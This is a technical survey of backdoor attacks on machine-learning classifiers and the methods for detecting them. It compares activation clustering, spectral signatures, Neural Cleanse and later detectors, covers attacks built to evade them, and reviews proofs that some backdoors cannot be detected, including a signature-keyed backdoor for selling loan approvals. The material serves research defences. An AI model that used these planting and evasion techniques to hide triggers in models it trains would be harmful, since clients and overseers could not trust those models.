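Chen and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and one text dataset. In MNIST, they inverted a pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger and labelled each poisoned digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0, so every class was both a source and a target of an attack. In the LISA traffic sign dataset, they merged the signs into five classes, added an image of a sticky note to stop signs, and labelled these as speed limit signs. In the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, they added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

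With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, 2-means clustering of the activations separated poisoned images from genuine ones with 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96%. Results were nearly identical with 15% and 33% poisoned. On the traffic signs and the reviews, both scores were 100%. The traffic-sign tests used 15% and 33% because Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a working backdoor by poisoning 10% or less of the target class.

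Running the same procedure on the raw MNIST pixels, with ten independent components and 2-means but no network, lowered accuracy to 58.6% and F1 to 15.8%. Calling every image clean would have been right about 90% of the time. With 33% poison, the raw pixels gave 90.8% accuracy and an F1 of 86.4%, still well below the results with activations. The clustering algorithm was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the network's representation of the images.

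The next tests used classes that contain several kinds of example, because 2-means might separate those kinds instead of separating poisoned from genuine data. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, "7+", and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s that carried the trigger. They also poisoned the class of warning signs, which is itself varied, with both stop signs and speed limit signs. The algorithm still separated poisoned from genuine examples, rather than 7s from 8s or one kind of poison from another. Its accuracy was 99.9% on the digits and 100% on the signs, and the other mixtures they tried gave similar results.

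These figures measure how cleanly 2-means divides a class that contains poison. Whether a defender could tell such a class from a clean one depends on the decision rules, which Chen and colleagues compared on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version:

| Class | ExRe, poisoned | ExRe, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
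|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 0.01 | 15.18 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 1 | 0 | 8.92 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| MNIST 2 | 0.01 | 8.35 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 3 | 0.01 | 6.49 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 4 | 0 | 15.47 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| MNIST 5 | 0 | 9.4 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 7+ | 0.01 | 23.74 | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| LISA speed limits | 0.13 | 3.54 | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
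| LISA warnings | 0 | 5.83 | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01 | 315.5 | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Exclusionary reclassification easily separates the two versions. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, so none came close to the threshold of 1. A few scores don't match the percentages that Chen and colleagues print alongside them, but the discrepancies are much too small to affect this result.

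The relative size of the clusters identifies poisoned classes when there is little poison. In the warning-sign class, where 30% of the examples were poisoned, the smaller cluster held 29% of the examples. It held 30% in two clean digit classes, so a defender who allowed for an attacker poisoning a third of a class would have flagged both.

The silhouette score is the weakest of the three. A threshold of 0.10 would flag three clean classes. A threshold of 0.12 would flag no clean classes but would miss two poisoned ones, the 2s (0.10) and the warning signs (0.09). Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than the same classes without poison, but the warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without it. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.25 indicates weak structure and one above 0.5 indicates reasonable structure. Only two of the ten poisoned classes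 scored above 0.25, although 2-means had divided all ten almost perfectly.

Chen and colleagues released the method in an open-source library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The documentation of its *art.defences.detector.poison* module describes a procedure that needs less computation. It first tests the clusters by their size or the distance between them, then rechecks the suspicious ones with exclusionary reclassification.

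### Inspecting and repairing

A defender may want to look at a suspicious cluster before deleting it. For images, Chen and colleagues arrange the cluster in a mosaic or average it into one picture. Their mosaic of poisoned images labeled as speed limits shows stop signs with a sticky note. For text, they use a topic model, which lists words that tend to occur together. Among reviews labeled negative, the larger cluster, with 4,798 examples, had topics with words like "bad" and "dull", while the smaller one, with 479, had "good" and "fun" along with the attacker's signature.

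The defender can repair the network by removing the poisoned examples and retraining from scratch. A faster way is to relabel the poisoned examples with their source class, which exclusionary reclassification has already identified, and continue training the existing network on them. On MNIST, this took 14 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 80 for retraining from scratch, and each of the 14 covered only the relabelled examples.

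Chen and colleagues tested this repair on a network trained with 33% poison. It reduced the error on a test set of clean and triggered images from 31–35% for every digit to at most 1.6%. Relabelling teaches the network to ignore the trigger, much as unlearning does in Neural Cleanse, but the defender uses the attacker's own examples and doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger.

### Why poison forms its own cluster

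Chen and colleagues attribute the separation to the poison's source class. A triggered stop sign still looks mostly like a stop sign. The network must learn to tell stop signs from speed limit signs to classify ordinary images correctly, and a successful backdoor leaves that ability intact. The activations of a triggered stop sign should therefore resemble those of other stop signs and differ from those of genuine speed limit signs. The network has no reason to learn differences within a class.

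The merged "7+" class provides some evidence. In a three-dimensional plot, the poison made from 4s, 5s and 6s lay close to the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from each other, presumably because they shared a label and training never required the network to distinguish them. This would also explain why 2-means still worked on the mixed classes. But Chen and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis, and one plot is weak evidence for it.

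"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" argues that an attacker trying to evade the method would have to make poisoned data whose activations resemble those of the target class, without knowing which network the defender will train. According to the paper, there is no obvious way to do this while keeping a trigger as convenient as a sticky note, though it calls for further work. Later attacks did make the clusters of poisoned and clean data harder to tell apart.

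### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of representation but replace the clustering with a single direction. For each class, they subtract the average representation R̄ from every example's representation R(x) and find the direction v in which the results vary most. In linear algebra this is the leading singular vector of the matrix of centred representations. Each example then gets the score

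```
score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²
```

which is large if the example lies far from the average along v. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network from scratch. If the defender expects at most ε poisoned examples in a class, the method removes 1.5ε, to leave some room for error.

A small group of poisoned examples can determine v because variance depends on squared distance. Suppose that 10% of a class is poisoned, that the average representations of the poisoned and clean examples are 10 units apart, and that each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. The gap adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 to the variance along the line between the two averages, so v points along that line. The average of the whole class is 1 unit from the clean average and 9 from the poisoned one, so a typical clean example has a score near 1² = 1 and a typical poisoned example has a score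 near 9² = 81.

Tran and colleagues prove that scores separate the two groups well if the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is now the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. In the example, the minimum squared distance is 60 and the actual one is 100. With 1% poison the minimum would be 600, so the averages would have to be at least about 24.5 units apart for the guarantee to hold.

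The experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, and the target class contained 250 or 500 poisoned images. In the 16 main runs, the attack success rate was between 74.2% and 99.9% before removal. After removal and retraining, it was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%, about the same as without an attack.

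Activation clustering left the most poison in the training set where the backdoor was weakest. With 250 poisoned images of planes labelled as birds, the attack succeeded only 74.2% of the time, and 57 of the 250 remained after removal. Those 57 had little effect, since the retrained network misclassified just 2% of triggered planes. The method also worked when cats and dogs were merged into one class of "pets", removing every triggered car labelled as a pet in all eight runs.

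Defenders cannot use spectral signatures to determine whether there was an attack, as Guo and colleagues point out. The method removes the same number of examples from every class, including the clean ones, and the defender has to guess the amount of poison in advance. It deletes 1.5 times the guessed number, so a guess of 500 per class removes 750 images from each class, at least 250 of them genuine even if the guess is right. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets the amount of poison to 33% by default and uses the same factor of 1.5, which by the published formula would remove about half of each class. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) avoids a fixed quota by flagging only examples whose scores are significantly above the mean.

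Tran and colleagues also tried their method on the raw images. It failed, even without the random flips and shifts used in training, which would have moved the trigger around. Clustering raw MNIST pixels also worked poorly, but the two groups explain the role of the network differently. Tran and colleagues say the trigger predicts the label so strongly that training amplifies its signal in the representation, whereas Chen and colleagues attribute the separation to the features of the source class. Their experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because every poisoned example both had a trigger and came from another class.

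## Later tests of both methods on neural networks

Every backdoor detector relies on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like, and *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detection is not well defined without them. Neural Cleanse assumes that only an infected class has a small trigger, that the trigger works on images from every class, and that it is a fixed pattern covering part of the image. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples form their own cluster in the last hidden layer, and that clean classes don't split in a similar way.

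Later experiments tested all of these assumptions. Researchers who were proposing their own detectors or attacks ran most of these experiments, so they had little reason to make the older methods perform as well as possible.

### Small triggers that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for small triggers in 56 models that others had trained normally and put online. Forty were image classifiers, fourteen processed text and two analysed program code. They counted a pattern as a natural backdoor if it worked and was no larger than a comparable planted trigger. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to one class. The planted trigger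 used for comparison covered 4.6%.

These numbers are less damaging to Neural Cleanse than they look. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best natural patches worked on 88.3% of images on average. Neural Cleanse requires a pattern to work on more than 99% of images, so its masks would probably have to be larger than these patches. Tao and colleagues also took the best result from five or six target classes per network, so the figures don't show that every class has a small trigger. The total of 315 is generous too, because it includes cases such as replacing half of an image with half of an image from another class, which nearly always changed the network's answer.

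Neural Cleanse found 24 of the 315 natural backdoors, all 24 of which were patches. The best of the three existing scanners that Tao and colleagues tried found 65. They treat this as a low detection rate, since an attacker could also exploit the backdoors that the scanners missed. But all 24 that Neural Cleanse found are false leads for a defender who wants to know whether somebody tampered with a model.

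The data seems to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests the networks had learned the same misleading details from the same images.

Small natural triggers can also hide a planted one, because Neural Cleanse compares each mask with the others. Suppose the target class of a ten-class network has a mask of size 12, as in the earlier example, but the clean classes have masks of 14, 18, 22, 25, 27, 30, 34, 38 and 45. The median is now 26 and the MAD is 8, so the target class has an anomaly index of 14 / (1.4826 × 8), or about 1.2. The test would not flag the network, even though the search had found the right trigger.

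The search may also find a natural trigger in the target class instead of the planted one. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that Neural Cleanse often returned a pattern that reliably made the network misclassify images but barely resembled the attacker's trigger. One pattern from a CIFAR-10 network looked like an airplane, and the network predicted "airplane".

They propose a calibrated search to avoid this. The defender first repairs the suspect network f by retraining it on a little trusted data, in a way that keeps its weights close to the original ones but pushes its internal representation away from the old one. The result is a second network f′, which should have lost the backdoor but kept most of its natural weaknesses. For each class c, the defender then looks for a pattern T that solves

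```
minimise over T:   ℓ(c, f(x + T)) + ℓ(y, f′(x + T))
```

where y is the correct class of the image x. The first term is small if the suspect network answers c, and the second is small if the repaired network still answers correctly. A natural trigger tends to fool both networks, which makes the second term large, while a planted trigger should fool only the unrepaired one.

Lukas and Kerschbaum measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random backdoored network gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. Against patch triggers, the calibrated search did better than Neural Cleanse for every number of poisoned images they tried. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.65 to 0.76 across six attacks, so even for the easiest attack it would misrank about one pair in four. On ImageNet it reached at least 0.95 for four attacks,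 but only 0.63 and 0.55 for the other two. The ImageNet experiments on patch triggers used only three models per setting.

Attacks with very few poisoned images were the hardest to detect. With five poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, the attack success rate was 69% and the detection AUC was 0.56. With 20, the attack success rate rose to 99% and the AUC to 0.80.

The calibration also depends on having a repair that works. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, theirs reduced the attack success rate to 4% or less for all six attacks on CIFAR-10, and cost at most two percentage points of accuracy. A defender who can do this has less need of a detector in the first place. The repair from Neural Cleanse, with the same amount of data, left BadNets triggers working 13% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 83% on ImageNet. Lukas and Kerschbaum explain that the recovered triggers were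 often too different from the real ones to be useful for unlearning, even where detection had succeeded. (They ran each of these repairs only once.)

The effect of network size on detection is less clear. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored network in each of eight settings, which paired four architectures of 19 to 152 layers with either CIFAR-10 or the German traffic signs. The trigger was a small patch covering 3.5% of the image, well within the range Neural Cleanse was designed for. The anomaly index classified both networks correctly in only one setting. It flagged both networks in two settings and neither in the other five, so it missed five of the eight backdoors and raised two false alarms.

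By contrast, Lukas and Kerschbaum found that backdoors tended to be easier to detect in larger models trained on larger datasets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the number of classes may matter more here than the size of the network. Neural Cleanse also did better on deep networks in *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), where it detected 18 of 20 BadNets backdoors in 121-layer CIFAR-10 networks and raised no false alarms on 20 clean ones. Depth alone therefore doesn't explain the failures that Qiu and colleagues saw, and one pair of networks per setting is too few to estimate how common such failures are.

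### Triggers that work only on some images

Class-specific backdoors, which work only on inputs from certain source classes, can evade Neural Cleanse unless the defender searches every pair of classes separately. Xu and colleagues tested detectors on 20 CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with SSDT, a class-specific attack that also uses a different trigger for each image. Neural Cleanse and three other trigger-search methods flagged none of the networks, while BAN, the detector that Xu and colleagues propose, flagged all 20.

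This test breaks two assumptions, because SSDT's triggers vary by image and work only from certain classes. Neural Cleanse also missed all 60 networks in which Xu and colleagues planted triggers that vary by image but work from every class. The varying trigger might therefore explain the whole failure on SSDT, and the SSDT test can't show how much the restriction to certain classes contributed.

In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used a white square in a fixed place as the trigger. Their backdoor responds to the square only if the image also has a harmless feature, such as a smile in a photograph of a face. They report that none of eleven defences, including Neural Cleanse, was robust against it. Searching for a trigger between each pair of classes would probably not help, because every class includes images that lack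 the feature, and the square has no effect on those.

### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse models a trigger as one fixed pattern applied to every image through one fixed mask. Some later attacks warp the whole image slightly, reduce its range of colours, or compute a new pattern for each image, so no single patch describes their triggers. The trait that the triggered images share appears only in the features the network extracts from them, so researchers call these feature-space backdoors.

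In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues (not the Neural Cleanse group) examined networks with six kinds of backdoor. In each network, a small set of neurons in the last convolutional layer had nearly the same activations for most triggered images, whatever else was in the picture. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for these neurons.

Let A be the part of the network up to that layer and B the rest. FeatureRE trains a small network F that turns a clean image into a triggered one, and at the same time looks for a mask m over the activations:

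```
minimise over F and m:   ℓ(y_t, B((1 − m)·a + m·t))
where   a = A(x)   and   t = average of m·A(F(x))
```

This is the blending formula from Neural Cleanse, applied to activations instead of pixels. During the search, the transformed image F(x) must stay close to x, the activations under the mask must vary little from one transformed image to the next, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. FeatureRE flags the network if the pattern it finds works more than 80% of the time. It doesn't look for an outlier among the classes, so the result doesn't depend on the number of classes.

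Wang, Mei and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for each of four attacks, using ten clean images per class. Out of 20 backdoors for each attack, FeatureRE found all the BadNets backdoors, 18 that used an image filter, 18 that warped the image and 19 that used a different pattern for each image. It wrongly flagged one clean network in each set of 20. K-arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse that searches for patches, also found all 20 BadNets backdoors, but it found none of the filter backdoors, 9 of the warping backdoors and 2 of those with a different pattern for each image.

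BAN takes another approach and changes the network's weights. It multiplies the weights and the constant of each neuron by factors close to 1, so that the neuron computes

```
h = φ((1 + δ)·w·h_prev + (1 + ξ)·b)
```

where h_prev stands for the activations of the layer before. It chooses δ and ξ, within a small limit, to make the network as wrong as possible on clean images. A clean network then makes mistakes in all directions. In a backdoored network, the shortcut to the target class is the easiest thing to disturb, so many of the mistakes end up in that class.

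The result varied from run to run, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They look for a small mask that selects the last-layer features needed for correct answers, and then remove those features. If the disturbed network assigns most clean images to one class from the remaining features, BAN reports a backdoor.

Xu and colleagues compared BAN with five earlier methods on CIFAR-10 networks of three architectures. The table shows totals for three of the methods across the three architectures, so each entry is out of 60 networks.

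| Attack | Trigger | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by FeatureRE | Flagged by BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean network | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 56 | 46 | 59 |
| Blend | Faint picture laid over the image | 59 | 48 | 55 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 34 | 47 | 59 |
| IAD | Different pattern for each image | 0 | 37 | 59 |
| Bpp | Reduced range of colours | 9 | 33 | 58 |

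Neural Cleanse found 96% of the BadNets and Blend backdoors but only 24% of the other three kinds. Its success on Blend is surprising because Blend's trigger covers much more of the image than a patch does. Perhaps a small part of the blended picture is enough to set off the backdoor, so the recovered mask can stay small. Neural Cleanse also raised no false alarms on 60 clean networks, which suggests that natural triggers rarely make a clean class stand out in CIFAR-10.

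FeatureRE did much worse here than in its own paper, finding 14 of 20 BadNets backdoors instead of all 20 with the same architecture and dataset. Xu and colleagues think that such methods concentrate on strong features and miss weak ones. In their measurements, BadNets and Blend left a weaker trace in the features than the warping, colour and per-image triggers, although a person would notice a BadNets patch more easily.

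FeatureRE's repair also gave mixed results. Wang, Mei and colleagues reported that it reduced the attack success rate to 0.26% on average. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it worked just as well on warping and per-image triggers, but after the repair BadNets triggers still succeeded 99.79% of the time and colour triggers 98.13%. BAN might also lose some of its advantage when others test it.

### Poison that does not stand apart

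In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) tested activation clustering against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs. They used it to filter incoming images, not to clean a training set, and gave it 10% of the clean test images for reference. The table shows the share of triggered images it caught and the share of clean images it wrongly flagged, averaged over five runs.

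| Attack | CIFAR-10, caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | Traffic signs, caught | Traffic signs, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 31.1% | 0.3% | 8.8% |
| Blend | 100% | 30.7% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Clean-label | 100% | 31.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 32.4% | 0.4% | 25.9% |
| ISSBA (invisible, differs by image) | 99.9% | 34.2% | 99.1% | 17.5% |
| IAD | 83.0% | 31.3% | 43.9% | 10.7% |
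| Average | 96.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 12.3% |

On the traffic signs, activation clustering missed almost every triggered image in four of the six attacks. The traffic-sign network also had a different architecture from the CIFAR-10 network, so the table alone can't show whether the data or the architecture caused the difference in results.

To find out why, Jebreel and colleagues calculated the average activations of clean target-class images at each layer, and measured how closely the activations of other images pointed in the same direction. In the second half of the network, the activations of clean target-class images moved towards this average first. Those of triggered images followed in later layers, once the network had responded to the trigger, so the gap between the two was widest at some layer in between. In the traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor, the gap had nearly closed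 by the last layer before the fully connected ones, the layer that most defences of this kind use.

Their own detector finds the layer at which clean images move most sharply towards their class average. It adds up an image's similarity to the class average at that layer and the two before it, and flags the image if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for clean images. It caught 98.1% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 with 1.3% false alarms, and 100% on the traffic signs with 5.9%. Poisoned and clean traffic-sign images therefore still differed, but activation clustering examined the wrong layer to detect the difference.

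The good result on clean-label poisoning is weak evidence that such poison can be found in a training set. The triggered images in this test came from other classes, so they still contained the features of those classes. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned training images belong to the target class, and their activations may well be much like those of the clean images in that class.

An attacker can also try to remove the separation between poisoned and clean examples altogether. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, first confirmed that the two separate under a wide range of existing attacks. They then designed attacks that avoid this separation, and defences that rely on it performed poorly. The published version, *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), reports that these attacks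 keep a high success rate and barely affect accuracy on clean images. This is much stronger evidence against the assumption of separation than the traffic-sign results, because choosing another layer may not help.

But the same attacks don't necessarily evade trigger search. Xu and colleagues planted one of them in 20 networks, and Neural Cleanse flagged 18. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum's calibrated search scored 0.73 and 0.65 on two of these attacks, compared with 0.76 on BadNets. On ImageNet, it scored at least 0.95 on the same two attacks. A defender who has the training data and some trusted images could use both kinds of method, and the attacker would then have to evade both.

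### Clean classes that split anyway

On CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged nearly all the triggered images, but also almost a third of the clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 images had a trigger, a filter with these average rates would reject nearly all 10 and about 315 of the 990 clean images.

The false-alarm rate stayed between 30.7% and 34.2% for all six attacks, so it probably depends more on the clean classes than on the attack. One likely reason is that 2-means splits clean classes too. In the 2018 experiments, the smaller cluster held 30% to 47% of a clean class, so a rule that treats the smaller cluster as poison would reject about that share of every clean class it was applied to.

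When the defender is cleaning a training set, however, losing a third of the clean examples may be tolerable, and exclusionary reclassification, which retrains the network, can save many of them. Jebreel and colleagues had to judge each image as it arrived, so they could not retrain each time. Their figures are a fair test of activation clustering as a filter, but a harsh test of its intended use, cleaning training sets.

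### Faulty measurements and false assumptions

Later work still uses the ideas behind both methods. Trigger search later did well in the TrojAI programme. Recent work on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean inputs differ in their internal representation, has mostly tried to find a better way to measure that difference. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, keep the assumption but object to measuring the difference by clustering or by distances. They apply the assumption to models that people share, so the idea behind activation clustering now also helps the kind of defender Neural Cleanse was made for. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) accepts that strong attacks can break the separation and uses influence, an estimate of how much each training example affects what the model learns.

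A detector can fail because its assumption is false or because it measures the right thing badly, and detection rates alone don't show which. BTI-DBF, another trigger-search method from 2024, uses a mask to divide a network's features into those that support the correct answer and those that lead to a wrong one. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it found only 5 of 20 BadNets backdoors and none of 20 Blend backdoors. These failures came largely from its formula, which put no limit on the size of the mask, so the search could do well by keeping every feature. When Xu and colleagues added a penalty on the mask's size, the method found 18 of the BadNets backdoors and all 20 Blend backdoors.

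Neural Cleanse's failure on per-image triggers looks like a fault of this kind. A fixed mask and pattern can't represent such a trigger, but FeatureRE and BAN both found traces of the shortcut in many of the same networks. Natural triggers are a more basic problem because they undermine the assumption that clean classes need much larger patterns. Even a perfect search would return small masks for some clean classes, so a defender would need something like the calibration to tell a planted trigger from a natural one.

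Attacks that break a defense's assumption also differ in how much they reduce a network's accuracy on clean images. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained networks to blur the pattern that FeatureRE looks for. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but the networks' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a user might notice before looking for a backdoor. Qi and colleagues found that the attacks on latent separability caused only a negligible loss of clean accuracy.

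## What has been proved about detecting backdoors

A proof about backdoor detection can cover every attack or every detector of some kind, whereas an experiment tests a detector only against particular attacks. But a proof holds only under its stated assumptions and for one task, which may be finding poisoned examples in the training data, deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor, or deciding whether an incoming input carries a trigger. A theorem about one task usually doesn't settle the others. The best-known result on decision trees, for instance, applies only to incoming inputs.

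### Poisoned examples and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj and colleagues, supports its claim that detection needs assumptions with examples rather than a theorem. The researchers pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on those photographs were more likely to predict "cat" when an image contained a hat. The poisoned images were fairly plausible, correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats, so there is no obvious reason for a detector to remove them. The paper also gives an example of a natural trigger. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ordinary ImageNet network more likely to predict "tennis ball".

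Tabular data can be ambiguous in the same way. If an installer appears mostly in harmless programs, a malware detector learns to treat it as a sign that a program is harmless, whether or not an attacker submitted those programs.

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have it. (The output measures how strongly the model prefers an example's label.) The strength of the feature is then the effect of one more such example:

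```
s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)
```

The proof assumes that, in models trained on a random part of the data, the trigger is stronger by some fixed amount than any other feature shared by equally many examples. The argument for this is that a model trained without poisoned examples doesn't respond to the trigger and a model trained with all of them does, so g, the model's response as a function of the number of poisoned examples, must rise steeply somewhere. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

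But this doesn't show where the steep rise occurs. In one setting with 5% poison, models trained on half the data had already learned the backdoor fully, so further poisoned examples had no effect and the measured strength was about zero. The assumption held again for models trained on 30% of the data.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured a feature's strength without knowing the trigger. They trained 100,000 networks for each setting, most of them on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a weight for every training example, so that the weights of the examples in a training set add up to roughly the output for that image of a network trained on that set. A feature is strong if the examples that share it have much larger weights for one another than examples without it have for them.

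They prove that if these sums are accurate enough and the trigger is strongest by a large enough amount, the strongest group of p examples is exactly the poisoned group, where p is the number of poisoned examples. The errors in the estimates are then too small to change which group comes first. In practice the defender doesn't know p, and finding the strongest group exactly is too slow, so the working detector uses a local search from many random starts, which the theorem doesn't cover. The detector did well in all eight settings, half of them clean-label. After removal and retraining, accuracy on triggered images rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%.

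Measuring strength requires only retraining a model and reading its output, so a defender could do it for boosted trees. The defender would first have to check whether adding up weights predicts a tree ensemble's output well, because Khaddaj and colleagues tested this only for networks.

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) studies poisoned data with two classes. It proves that a quantity it calls memorization capacity determines how vulnerable a learning problem is. This quantity depends on the data, the class of models and the changes an attacker can make to an input. It also proves that, under suitable assumptions, learning a classifier free of the backdoor is equivalent to identifying and deleting the poisoned examples.

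### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A defender who has to judge a finished model is in a worse position. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest firm that trains a model for a client, as in *BadNets*, but can do more than poison the data. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the firm can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

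One construction for planting a backdoor in any classifier uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The firm that trains the classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and adds a checker that overrides the classifier's answer when the signature is valid. A firm that supplied a bank's loan model could sell customers advice on changing a few bits of their application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to guarantee approval.

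Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ, since that would require forging a signature. So testing the model on more inputs doesn't help. But someone who reads the model's code may see the part that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

A firm could attach such a checker to a boosted ensemble, but the result would no longer be an ordinary ensemble. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to write a checker as a shallow neural network, but they don't show how to write one as a sum of trees. A client who accepts only a standard file of trees might therefore be safe from this construction.

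A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has every weight and all the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this guarantee is strictly stronger, since such a person can also run the model. It also covers far fewer models, namely two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights. In one of them, the classifier adds up terms of the form

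```
w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))
```

where the w_i are trained and the g_i and b_i are random. The firm draws the random numbers from a slightly altered distribution that depends on a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input shifts each cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of every term and so the predicted class. Telling the altered distribution from the proper one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. The firm can use the agreed algorithm and the agreed data, and tamper only with the random number generator.

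Later constructions cover more networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) plants a backdoor of this kind in pretrained image classifiers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, treat networks with many layers whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. Even a test with unlimited computing time could hardly tell their backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. Their backdoor lets the trainer change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same. They also note that in the 2022 construction based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

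None of these constructions covers tree ensembles. Boosted trees have no random weights to tamper with. Training may pick rows and columns at random for each tree, but the data then determine the splits, which probably leaves less room to hide a backdoor. Whether anyone could hide one equally well in a tree ensemble is an open question.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defense that does not require detecting the backdoor. The defender averages the model's output over noisy copies of each input, so a trigger much smaller than the noise can hardly change the average. This works for any model, including tree ensembles, but the average is provably accurate only if the true relation between inputs and labels is smooth. An attacker who knows the noise level can also use a larger trigger.

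Attackers who can only poison the data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers poisoning in which information about the trigger enters training only through the labels. If training on the attacker's examples teaches the model which inputs count as triggered, a defender with equally many examples, each marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and learn the same rule. The argument doesn't depend on the type of model, so it covers boosted trees. But the defender must already have triggered examples, and Kaneko stresses that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result also doesn't cover clean-label poisoning, the main threat to malware detectors, because correct labels carry no information about the trigger.

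### A game with a random trigger

Because of these negative results, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender still receives a complete model that the attacker may have changed in any way, but also receives one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f with two possible outputs from an agreed class of functions.
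2. The game draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, and has to tell which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

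The order of the steps matters. Suppose the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. He could pick the f that outputs 1 on x*, then choose an f* that moves the 1 to another random input. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so he could only guess.

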